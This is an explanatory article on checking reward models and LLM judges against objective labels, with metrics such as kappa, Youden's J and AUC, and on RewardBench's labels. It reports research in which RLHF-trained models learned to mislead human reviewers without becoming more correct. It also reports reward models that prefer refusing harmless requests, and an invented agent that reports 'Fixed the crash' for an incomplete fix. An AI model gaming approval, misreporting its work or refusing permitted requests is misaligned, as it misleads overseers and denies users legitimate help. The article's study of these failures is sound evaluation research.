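# Checking reward models and LLM judges against test results and other objective labels

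## Reward models, LLM judges and the labels used to check them

Reward models and LLM judges automatically grade the output of AI systems. A reward model is trained to give a response a numerical score for quality or correctness. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade an output or to choose the better of two. Developers rely on both because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because much of what language models write can't be checked by a simple program with an answer key. But graders make mistakes, and their scores don't show when they have accepted wrong work. Researchers measure how often this happens by running the grader on work whose correctness they can determine without relying on anyone's opinion, then counting the errors.

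An invented example shows the problem in miniature. An online shop has a page with each customer's average order value. A user files a bug report: the page crashes for customers who have no completed orders, and it should show 0. An AI coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands) answers with a patch, a proposed change to the code, which adds two lines:

```python
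def average_order(orders):
    if not orders:      # added by the patch
        return 0        # added by the patch
    completed = [o for o in orders if o.status == "completed"]
    return sum(o.total for o in completed) / len(completed)
```

The patch works for a customer who has never ordered anything, but the page still crashes for a customer whose only order was cancelled. That customer's list of orders is not empty, but the next line filters out the cancelled order, and the last line then divides by zero. The two added lines look right, and an LLM judge that reads only those lines and the bug report approves the patch.

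The shop's developers fix the bug properly by putting the check below the filter. Their version is the reference solution, the known correct solution to a task (for code, people often call it the gold patch). The agent's trajectory is the full record of its run, including its steps, tool calls, the observations it received and its final message, which here is "Fixed the crash."

### How a reward model learns to score

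Training usually starts from pairs. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a hidden positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If each strength is written as e raised to a score s, the fraction simplifies to

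P(A is preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, so equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a lead of one point gives 0.73. The training loss for each pair is −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)). This is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 when it scores it one point lower. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss.

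The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that only differences between scores matter in this rule, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A score of 4 therefore does not mean "correct". Two broken patches for the shop page would still each receive a score, one higher than the other. The rule also does not include the annotator's reasons for choosing. If annotators prefer the tidy two-line patch to a clumsy one that works, training raises the tidy patch's score.

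Developers can instead train on correctness. An outcome reward model learns from single responses labelled correct or incorrect, and it outputs the probability that an answer is right. Because the label covers only the final answer, it doesn't identify errors in the reasoning. A process reward model is trained on a label for each step so that it can catch those errors. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) describes an outcome reward model for coding agents. The model reads a whole trajectory and predicts one word, YES for resolved or NO for unresolved. Its score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of the two words. The training labels came from running tests on the agents' patches. Such a score is meant to have an absolute meaning, so nine in ten runs that score 0.9 should have succeeded.

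### How an LLM judge grades

An LLM can act as a judge with only a prompt and no additional training. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three setups that are still in use: the judge grades one output, compares two outputs, or grades using a reference answer. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists the forms a verdict can take as numerical scores, yes-or-no answers, pairwise choices and multiple-choice selections.

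Each arrangement has drawbacks. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly as systems are added (ten systems make 45 pairs, a hundred make 4,950), and a comparison shows which output is better without showing whether either is right. Grading each output separately takes fewer judgments, but absolute scores tend to shift when the judge model changes and can miss small differences between outputs. A reference answer helps where one exists. When Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten maths questions, each with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 with a reference answer.

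A rubric, or checklist of requirements, can replace a reference answer. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent explores the code and then writes the checklist, giving each item a weight from 1 to 3. A judge marks each item met or unmet without running any code, and the patch's score is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. Suppose the shop's rubric has "shows 0 for a customer with no orders" (weight 3), "shows 0 when every order was cancelled" (weight 3) and "changes nothing unrelated" (weight 1). If the judge marks accurately, the flawed patch scores 4/7, or 0.57. If the rubric omits the item about cancelled orders, the same patch gets full marks.

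Reward models and LLM judges overlap. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) treats an LLM judge as a form of generative reward model, because developers can train on its preferences just as they train on a reward model's scores.

### Where the verdicts go

The most visible use of LLM judges is in reporting results. A developer runs a new model on a set of tasks and publishes the judge's average verdict. An error in that result misleads readers but doesn't change the model.

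In best-of-N selection, the developer samples N candidates and keeps the one that the grader scores highest. Raghavendra and colleagues did this with 16 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real software projects. With patches from the model Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, picking by rubric score resolved 54.2% of the tasks, compared with 39.6% for picking at random. A perfect selector would have resolved 65.6%, so on roughly one task in nine the grader picked a broken patch when at least one of the 16 worked.

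Graders also filter training data, and the next model learns to imitate any output they wrongly accept. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward, so training moves the model towards whatever scores well. This requires more of a grader than selection does, because reinforcement learning uses every candidate's score, while selection only needs a working candidate to score highest. Shum and colleagues found two reward models that improved selection almost equally, by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning was steady with one but became unstable and collapsed with the other, which often gave high scores to failed runs and low scores to successful ones.

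### Why agreement with people is not enough

Researchers first validated LLM judges by comparing them with human voters. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with one another. This is good evidence that a judge can predict people's preferences, but poor evidence that it recognises correct work, because a judge and a reviewer who both miss the same bug still agree. For example, if a busy reviewer glances at the shop patch and approves it, a judge that also approves it is counted as correct.

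Voters respond to presentation as well as substance. On the voting platform described in *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes between answers of different lengths. In about 137,000 French-language votes, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found that bold type and varied vocabulary were the most consistent correlates of winning. Longer answers may also be better, and votes alone cannot show whether voters preferred the length or the quality. Preference and ability are still related, since human ratings of ten models in *RSI Arena* correlated with benchmark progress at 0.73. LLM judges did worse in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), which found no correlation between their preferences and concrete measures of knowledge, safety and instruction following.

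Tan and colleagues argue that responses should be compared first on whether they follow the instruction, then on correctness, and on style only if they are equal on both. For example, when the question is what the capital of Spain is, they rank "Barcelona", which is wrong, above "1+1=2", which is true but doesn't answer the question. Crowd workers can judge instruction-following and style quickly enough, but they mostly lack the expertise and time to check a proof or a program, so on hard problems they fall back on what looks plausible.

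Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which measured both human approval and correctness. They trained small models against rewards modelled on human judgement, then had people review the results under time limits. On questions about long passages, training with a reward model built from public arena votes raised approval by 9.4 points while correctness barely changed, and the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests available, because a pilot had shown that reviewers typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. Approval rose by 14.3 points, again with almost no gain in correctness, and reviewers' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The shop patch would do well under such a reward, because a customer with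 no orders and a customer with two ordinary ones are the cases a hurried reviewer would try.

Wen and colleagues could see this only because they had labels that did not come from the reviewers.

### Objective anchors

An objective anchor is a label determined by a test run, a known answer, an end state or a planted fault rather than by opinion. Each of these measures something narrower than the overall quality of the work.

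For code, the labels usually come from test results. SWE-bench, the 2023 benchmark that SWE-bench Verified is based on, takes its tasks from resolved issues in 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and must pass after the fix. The other already passes and must still pass afterwards, to show that the fix broke nothing else. These hidden tests decide whether a patch counts as correct, and the patch's author does not see them. For the shop, they might look like this.

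| Hidden test | Requirement | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No orders: page shows 0 | must change to passing | fails | passes |
| One cancelled order: page shows 0 | must change to passing | fails | fails |
| Completed orders of 10 and 20: page shows 15 | must keep passing | passes | passes |
| Completed order of 10, cancelled order of 50: page shows 10 | must keep passing | passes | passes |

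SWE-bench gives no partial credit, as *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) notes, so a patch that passes three of four tests is labelled "incorrect", the same as one that fixes nothing. The label covers only behaviour on the inputs in the tests, and the same patch would be labelled "correct" if the failing test were removed. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found wrong patches that passed every developer test. A program can also pass its tests and still be insecure or hard to read, as Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, though they still regard running the code as the most faithful signal for this kind of task. Tests can also reject good patches, a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

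For exam questions, mathematics and puzzles with known answers, a program can compare the final answer with a key. Tan and colleagues built their benchmark this way, sampling several responses to each question from one model and pairing a correct one with an incorrect one. Their checker marked some correct answers wrong because of minor formatting issues, so they had a second model check each answer and dropped the cases where the two disagreed. This method checks only the final answer, not the reasoning, so someone who guesses that the shop page should show 0 gets the same label as someone who worked it out.

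For agents that act on a system, the objective label can be the state in which they leave it. *τ-bench* (2024) simulates customer-service conversations, then compares the final database with the correct one. This works because each task is written so that the rules and the customer's wishes permit only one outcome. If several outcomes were acceptable, a single target state would cause some good work to be marked as a failure. The benchmark can also check that the agent gave the customer required information, such as a price. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds checks on particular conditions, such as whether a phone service is connected. The end-state check doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the conversation, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) observes. It also doesn't show whether the agent followed the correct procedure. If an agent refunds an order without first confirming that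 the customer is eligible, and the customer happens to be eligible, the database will still match the target.

Planting faults reverses the procedure. The researcher starts from correct work and breaks it in a known place. For example, moving the check in the shop's reference solution from below the filter to above it produces the flawed patch, so the researcher already knows that the patch is flawed and where. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) did this with the trajectories of a scripted customer-service agent. It made a single edit to a correct run, such as leaving out the eligibility check, and replayed the edited run so that every later observation was genuine. The dataset has 300 faulty runs, covering six types of fault, and 100 clean runs, all labelled exactly and at no annotation cost.

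Planted faults may not resemble natural ones. When Mohammadi had a real model drive the agent for 60 episodes, his automatic checks flagged 13, all for stopping too early. Those checks could not detect two of the six planted fault types, so they could have missed natural faults of those types. A planted fault also tests a judge only if it changes what the judge reads. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) states formally that if a fault leaves the judge's view unchanged, the judge has no basis for treating the faulty run differently from the clean one. For example, a judge that sees only the message "Fixed the crash" reads the same message wherever the check is placed in the code.

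### How expert labels differ

Experts can assess much that no anchor covers, such as whether a patch is readable or a research plan is sensible. But their labels are still opinions, and experts disagree. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts labelled each of 100 samples, and the best LLM judge matched their majority preference 75.3% of the time. Agreement was 78–84% on whether a response addressed the requirements and only 50–66% on clarity of execution. On individual rubric items, the judges were stricter than the experts. The judges may have been too harsh or the experts too lenient, and the labels alone aren't enough to tell which. By contrast, anyone unsure about the shop patch can check it by running the page for a customer with one cancelled order.

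The boundary between objective labels and human judgement is blurred in places. Wen and colleagues used reading questions whose answer key came from a majority vote among three to five people working without a time limit. People also write the hidden tests, and OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks before choosing the 500 in the Verified set. But people make these judgements before the output under review exists, so an answer cannot change its label by being persuasive.

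## How a judge's errors are measured

Suppose a researcher runs hidden tests on 4,000 patches and finds that 3,700 (92.5%) are correct. An LLM judge, asked to accept or reject each patch, accepts 96% of the correct ones and rejects 25% of the wrong ones. These invented rates are close to those Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured in *Beyond Consensus* for LLM judges of feedback on students' programs. The judge therefore accepts 3,552 correct patches and 225 wrong ones, and rejects 148 correct patches and 75 wrong ones.

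| | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 3,552 (true positives, TP) | 225 (false positives, FP) | 3,777 |
| Judge rejects | 148 (false negatives, FN) | 75 (true negatives, TN) | 223 |
| Total | 3,700 | 300 | 4,000 |

The common measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | (TP + TN) / all | 90.7% |
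| True positive rate (TPR) | share of correct outputs that the judge accepts | TP / (TP + FN) | 96% |
| True negative rate (TNR) | share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects | TN / (TN + FP) | 25% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of wrong outputs that the judge accepts | FP / (FP + TN) | 75% |
| Precision | share of accepted outputs that are correct | TP / (TP + FP) | 94.0% |

Many papers call the true positive rate sensitivity or recall, and the true negative rate specificity. Papers about catching faults often count a fault as the "positive", which swaps the two rates, so a reader comparing papers has to check which outcome each one counts as positive.

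An accuracy of 90.7% sounds respectable. But a judge that accepted all 4,000 patches unread would score 92.5%.

### The effect of the share of correct outputs

Accuracy is an average of the two rates, weighted by the mix of outputs. If s is the share of outputs that are correct,

accuracy = s × TPR + (1 − s) × TNR.

With s at 0.925, the judge's poor record on wrong patches makes up only 7.5% of the weight. The next table keeps the judge exactly as it is and changes only the mix. (The last column, kappa, is explained below.)

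| Share correct | Accuracy | Pass rate the judge reports | Precision | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 90.7% | 94.4% | 94.0% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 60.5% | 85.5% | 56.1% | 0.21 |
| 20% | 39.2% | 79.2% | 24.2% | 0.10 |

In the top row, the judge overstates the pass rate by about two points, which few people would worry about. In the middle row, it reports a pass rate of 85.5% for a coding agent that succeeds half the time. In the bottom row, about 24% of the patches it accepts are correct, compared with 20% of all patches. Accuracy alone therefore hides leniency, especially on easy tasks, where most outputs are right. A developer who validates a judge on easy tasks learns very little about how reliable it will be on hard ones.

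The precision column follows from

precision = s × TPR / (s × TPR + (1 − s) × FPR),

and it limits what the judge can do as a selector. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, analyses a system that samples N candidates and submits a random one from those that the verifier accepts. However large N gets, the chance that the submitted candidate is correct never exceeds the precision. Suppose every task gives the agent a 20% chance per attempt. Ten attempts then include at least one working patch 89% of the time, but with the example judge choosing, the system submits a working patch on only about 24% of tasks. It has nearly reached that ceiling by the third attempt.

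### Cohen's kappa

Cohen's kappa tries to remove the credit that a judge gets for agreement that would have happened anyway. It compares the observed agreement, Po (here the accuracy), with Pe, the agreement expected if verdicts and labels kept their overall proportions but had nothing to do with each other:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the middle row of the table, half of all the patches are correct and the judge accepts 85.5% of all the patches, so the agreement expected by chance is Pe = 0.855 × 0.5 + 0.145 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.605 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.21. Values above 0.8 count as strong agreement and values from 0.6 to 0.8 as moderate, by the convention in *AdversaBench* (2026).

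Kappa is usually much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports both for 21 judges on MT-Bench, and raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. The judge with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511.

Kappa also depends on the mix of correct and wrong outputs. A far better judge, one that is right about 96% of correct outputs and 96% of wrong ones, has a kappa of 0.92 if half the outputs are wrong but 0.31 if only 1% are. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), LLM judges looked for violations by coding agents. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on file reading, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two kinds of violation that agents rarely committed, even though raw agreement was high. A kappa near zero can therefore mean that the judge is useless or only that the fault is rare. To tell which,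 readers need the judge's accuracy on correct outputs and its accuracy on wrong ones.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the true labels are known. Kappa, which makes this correction, was designed to compare two annotators when neither has the true labels. With those labels, one can report how often the judge is right on correct outputs and how often it is right on wrong ones.

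### Leniency and inability

A judge that lets most wrong patches through may be unable to see what is wrong with them, may tend to accept patches when unsure, or both. The true negative rate is low in either case. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) separates the two causes with a simple probability model. With probability Pc, the judge evaluates the output properly and gives the right verdict. Otherwise, it guesses "correct" with probability P+, regardless of the output.

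A correct output can win acceptance by either route, and a wrong output only by a guess:

TPR = Pc + (1 − Pc) × P+

FPR = (1 − Pc) × P+

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves Pc = TPR − FPR. Since the false positive rate is one minus the true negative rate, this is the same as

Pc = TPR + TNR − 1,

and the second line then gives P+ = FPR / (1 − Pc).

For the example judge, Pc = 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, and P+ = 0.75 / 0.79, or about 0.95. On this account, the judge properly evaluates about one patch in five and accepts about 95% of the rest by guessing. It is very lenient, but it is also poor at evaluating patches. Even if its guesses were evenly split (P+ = 0.5), it would accept only 60.5% of correct patches and reject only 60.5% of wrong ones.

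On a set that is half correct and half wrong, that even-handed judge and the lenient one both have an accuracy of 60.5%. A judge with the same Pc that guessed "wrong" every time would also score 60.5%. So balancing the test set stops a judge from getting high accuracy by accepting everything, but accuracy on a balanced set still doesn't show whether the judge is lenient.

Statisticians know the quantity TPR + TNR − 1 as Youden's J, and Collot and colleagues show why it matters for comparing AI systems. If two agents truly differ by some amount, the judge reports that difference multiplied by J. With the example judge, agents that solve 60% and 50% of their tasks get reported pass rates of 87.6% and 85.5%, so a ten-point lead shrinks to about two. In 100,000 simulated scenarios, Collot and colleagues chose among three judges by various measures. Choosing by balanced accuracy, the plain average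 of the two rates, found the judge that best ranked the systems 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for accuracy. (Balanced accuracy and J always put judges in the same order.)

J is still not the right measure for every purpose. In another of the paper's examples, one judge flags 25% of the positive cases with a precision of 0.71, and a second flags 20% with a precision of 1.00. J is higher for the first judge, at 0.225 compared with 0.20. A developer using the verdicts to pick training examples would probably want the second, because it selects no bad examples and its only drawback is a smaller dataset.

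P+ has a practical meaning of its own. Putting the two equations together gives

reported pass rate = Pc × true pass rate + (1 − Pc) × P+.

The judge's errors pull every measured pass rate towards P+, so it overstates the pass rates of systems below P+ and understates those of systems above it. For the example judge, P+ is 95%, so it overrates nearly every system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its P+ works out to 75%, so it would underrate a very good system.

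### What Thakur and colleagues found, and what the model assumes

Thakur and colleagues had nine models answer 400 trivia questions and had LLM judges mark the answers using reference answers. People supplied the true labels, but they rarely disagreed on these questions, with individual annotators matching the majority 98.5% of the time. The judges were models from 2023 and 2024 that have long been superseded, so the results don't describe current judges.

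P+ was above 0.5 for ten of the eleven LLM judges. The exception was JudgeLM-7B, a small model trained specifically for judging, at 0.19.

| Judge | Pc | P+ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Thakur and colleagues read a P+ above 0.5 as a tendency to say "correct" when in doubt. That seems fair, but such a judge doesn't necessarily inflate scores. On average, people marked 69.8% of the answers correct. GPT-4 Turbo, whose P+ is close to that share, marked 68.6% correct, while the equally able Llama-3 70B marked 72.4%. Papers also define "leniency" differently. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) defines it as the judge's average total minus the true total, and by that kind of definition GPT-4 Turbo was slightly strict.

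The model assumes three things: the judge is never wrong when it evaluates an output properly, it is equally likely to do so for correct and wrong outputs, and its guesses are unrelated to whether the output is correct. The two rates can't test these assumptions, because a model with two unknowns will fit two numbers exactly. A judge that never guesses but looks for faults, finding a real one in 25% of wrong patches and imagining one in 4% of correct patches, would have the same rates as the example judge.

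There is also direct evidence that the chance of a proper evaluation varies with the type of error. When Thakur and colleagues sorted one model's wrong answers by type, GPT-4 Turbo rejected 98.3% of those that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of incomplete ones. A test set with more incomplete answers would have given the same judge a lower Pc, so estimates made on one set of outputs may not hold for another.

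Psychologists have argued over the same equations for decades. In a recognition-memory experiment, people say whether they saw a word earlier, and some say "yes" when unsure. Hill and Windmann (2014), in *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments*, compute memory and bias with formulas identical to those for Pc and P+. They also describe the main rival, signal detection theory, in which there is no separate state of guessing. Every item produces some amount of evidence, and the person says "yes" when it passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies this theory to language models deciding when to act, with the formulas

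d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR) and c = −½ × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)],

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The sensitivity d′ is the ability to tell the two kinds apart, and c is the position of the threshold, negative for a lenient judge.

The example judge has a d′ of about 1.08 and a c of about −1.21, so it is lenient under both theories. If it became neutral, signal detection theory predicts that it would be right on about 70% of correct patches and 70% of wrong ones, while the model of Thakur and colleagues predicts 60.5% for each. A stricter prompt could therefore improve its accuracy much more if signal detection theory is closer to the truth. To test which theory fits better, one could prompt the same judge at several levels of strictness and check whether TPR − FPR stays constant. Hill and Windmann report that in memory research, some studies favour one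 theory, some favour the other, and some find that the two agree.

### Graders that output scores

A reward model returns a number, as does an LLM judge asked for a probability. A threshold, such as accepting everything that scores 0.5 or higher, turns these scores into verdicts, and the measures above then apply. But the error rates change with the threshold, so researchers also evaluate the scores themselves, mostly in three ways.

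AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one. The definition in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) counts ties as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to loose.

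Calibration error measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It is computed by sorting the outputs into groups by score, taking the gap between each group's average score and its share of correct outputs, and averaging the gaps, with larger groups weighted more. Shum and colleagues give the example of outputs that score 0.9 but are correct only 60% of the time, a gap of 0.3. Calibration and AUC measure different things. If half of all patches work, a grader that gives every patch 0.5 has a calibration error of zero, but its scores don't separate working patches from broken ones.

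Best-of-N accuracy is the share of tasks on which the candidate the judge scores highest, out of N, is correct. It means little without the accuracy of random and perfect selection from the same candidates. In Raghavendra and colleagues' rubric experiment, the grader closed 56% of the gap between random and perfect selection.

Here are scores from two invented graders for six patches to the shop page.

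| Patch | Works? | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | yes | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 4 | no | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | no | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 6 | no | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both graders score patch 1 highest, and it works, so they do equally well at best-of-6 selection. There are nine ways to pair a working patch with a broken one. Grader A scores the working patch higher in all nine, for an AUC of 1. Grader B does so only in the three pairs that include patch 1, for an AUC of 0.33, worse than chance. When the scores are grouped into those above and below 0.5, the calibration error is 0.20 for grader A and 0.58 for grader B. Reinforcement learning with grader B would reward the three broken patches more than two of the working ones. Shum and colleagues saw a similar problem with one of their two reward models.

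The reverse happens too. If grader A's score for patch 4 rises to 0.95, the grader's AUC drops to 0.67, still twice grader B's, but it now picks a broken patch.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, work out when AUC does predict selection. With two independent candidates for a task, either both are correct, or one is and the grader has to find it, so

best-of-2 accuracy = s² + 2s(1 − s) × AUC.

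If 20% of candidates are correct and AUC is 0.8, the higher-scoring of two candidates is correct 29.6% of the time. For N = 2, AUC and the share of correct candidates fully determine this accuracy. As N grows, the winner comes from higher in the range of scores, so accuracy depends on how common correct outputs are, relative to wrong ones, at the very top. AUC averages over the whole range and doesn't determine that ratio. Dorner and colleagues had two models of different sizes grade answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Selection worked equally well with either grader when there were few candidates, but the results diverged as the number rose. They also prove that results at small N generally cannot predict results at large N.

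The AUC also depends on which pairs are compared. If a researcher pools outputs from many tasks, a grader can get a good AUC partly by giving high scores to patches for easy tasks, where most patches work. That doesn't help in choosing among patches for the same task. For one set of scores on SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 with all tasks pooled and 0.75 within tasks.

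## RewardBench and RewardBench 2

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better ("chosen") response and a worse ("rejected") one. The reward model scores the two responses separately, and its accuracy is the share of prompts where the chosen response scores higher. Random scoring would be right half the time. This accuracy amounts to an AUC measured within prompts, with one pair per prompt.

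### Where the RewardBench labels come from

Lambert and colleagues took most of the pairs from existing datasets and arranged them in four sections.

| Section | Prompts | Chosen and rejected responses | Basis of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | a strong model's answer and a weak model's, or answers that GPT-4 rated far apart | model rankings and GPT-4 ratings, checked by hand |
| Chat Hard | 456 | answers that GPT-4 rated close together, or a real answer and a polished answer to a slightly different question | GPT-4 ratings and human curation |
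| Safety | 740 | a refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal | a view of what a model should refuse, checked by hand |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | working and buggy code, or right and wrong mathematics | correctness |

Only the Reasoning section has objective labels. It contains 984 pairs of programs (164 in each of six programming languages) and 447 pairs of maths solutions. These make up 48% of the prompts but only a quarter of the overall score, which averages the four sections equally. Their weight drops to 22% when the average includes a fifth section, Prior Sets, which contains older human-preference data and has half the weight of the others. Annotators disagree so often that the maximum accuracy on some data of this kind is 60–70%.

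Even when the label is correct, a reward model can also pick the right answer for the wrong reason. In most of the code pairs, the two programs differ by only one or two tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), so length and tidiness are very little help in telling them apart. The maths pairs are easier to game because a person wrote each chosen solution and a language model wrote each rejected one. A reward model that could tell human from machine prose might do well without checking the steps. Lambert and colleagues acknowledge that the formats in this section may contain misleading cues.

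RewardBench does guard against some other shortcuts. Its pairs are designed so that the chosen response is about as long as the rejected one, or shorter, so preferring long answers doesn't raise a reward model's score. The Safety section includes 250 harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a novelist asking how to describe an assassination. These expose reward models that prefer refusals whether or not the request is dangerous. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat preferred the refusal for 93% of one set of dangerous requests, but preferred the helpful answer for only 42% of the harmless ones. UltraRM-13b had the opposite fault, preferring the refusal for only 18% of the same dangerous requests and the helpful answer for 95% of the harmless ones. The section average hides much of this, since a reward model that always preferred refusals could still get 490 of the 740 pairs right.

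The trick questions in Chat Hard exposed another weakness. Starling-RM-34B chose correctly in 92% of the pairs whose two responses GPT-4 had rated similarly. But it chose correctly in only 31%, well below chance, when the rejected response was a good answer to a similar but different question.

### Saturation, leaked prompts and wrong labels

The best open reward model in the 2024 paper, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, scored 89.0, or 90.8 without Prior Sets, which later comparisons usually leave out. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) reports that a larger model, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, has since reached 95.0. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) reports scores of up to 98.9 on Chat, 97.6 on Reasoning, and 89.7 even on Chat Hard. With so little room left for improvement, a lead of a point or two is weak evidence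 that one reward model is better than another.

Some of the rise may also come from RewardBench prompts leaking into training data. RewardBench took its prompts from public datasets, and developers draw training data from many of the same sources. Ghazaryan and Dönmez note that, for version 0.2 of the Skywork reward models, the developers removed 4,957 training pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts.

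*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) looks for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including both versions of RewardBench, using results from 114 models. (Land also co-wrote RewardBench 2.) Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones do, even on a hard question, so if the match rate falls as ability rises, the label is probably wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted two curves to the results, one on which the strongest models always match the label and one on which they never do, and compared the fits.

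The second curve fitted better for 874 questions, and 81% of these were mislabelled or debatable, compared with 3% of the rest. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after combining the opinions of several strong models, so if those models all make the same mistake, this method will count a correct label as an error.

But some of the errors are clear. One RewardBench question is about business etiquette in Japan. The chosen answer includes the false claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the rejected one gives sensible advice about hierarchy, titles and punctuality. The pair comes from the subset built on GPT-4's close ratings, so newer graders are scored against an older judge's mistake. Objective labels can also inherit errors from their source. Land and Bikel found mistakes from the GSM8K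 maths problems repeated in later benchmarks.

### How RewardBench 2 works

In *RewardBench 2* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tried to make the test harder and keep its prompts out of training data. About 70% of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed to chatbots and agreed to share. The team also checked the prompts against twenty widely used evaluations and found no overlap.

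In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model has to give the correct response the highest score of the four, so the accuracy of random guessing falls from 50% to 25%.

RMB, a 2024 benchmark by Enyu Zhou and colleagues, scores reward models on pairs and longer lists. A list has one winner and several losers, and the reward model gets the point only if it prefers the winner to every loser. Its accuracy on lists therefore can't exceed its accuracy on the pairs inside them. For example, suppose a reward model prefers the correct response to a wrong one 90% of the time. If a list has three wrong responses, all drawn independently in the same way, the model ranks the correct one first between 73% (0.9³) and 90% of the time. The result is near 90% if its failures are concentrated in a few prompts, and near 73% if they are spread evenly.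 Lists test a grader much as best-of-N selection does. But RMB's preferences come from an LLM judge, as Malik and colleagues point out, so using lists doesn't make its labels objective.

RewardBench 2 labels its responses differently in each domain.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | How the team set the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors | two LLM judges had to agree |
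| Precise instruction following | 160 | it breaks a stated constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | a program checked the constraint |
| Math | 183 | wrong answer | majority vote among models' answers, then a hand check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | it complies when it should refuse | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a hand check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | it answers an altered version of the question | the way the team generated the response |
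| Ties | 102 | it is not among the valid answers | written and checked by hand |

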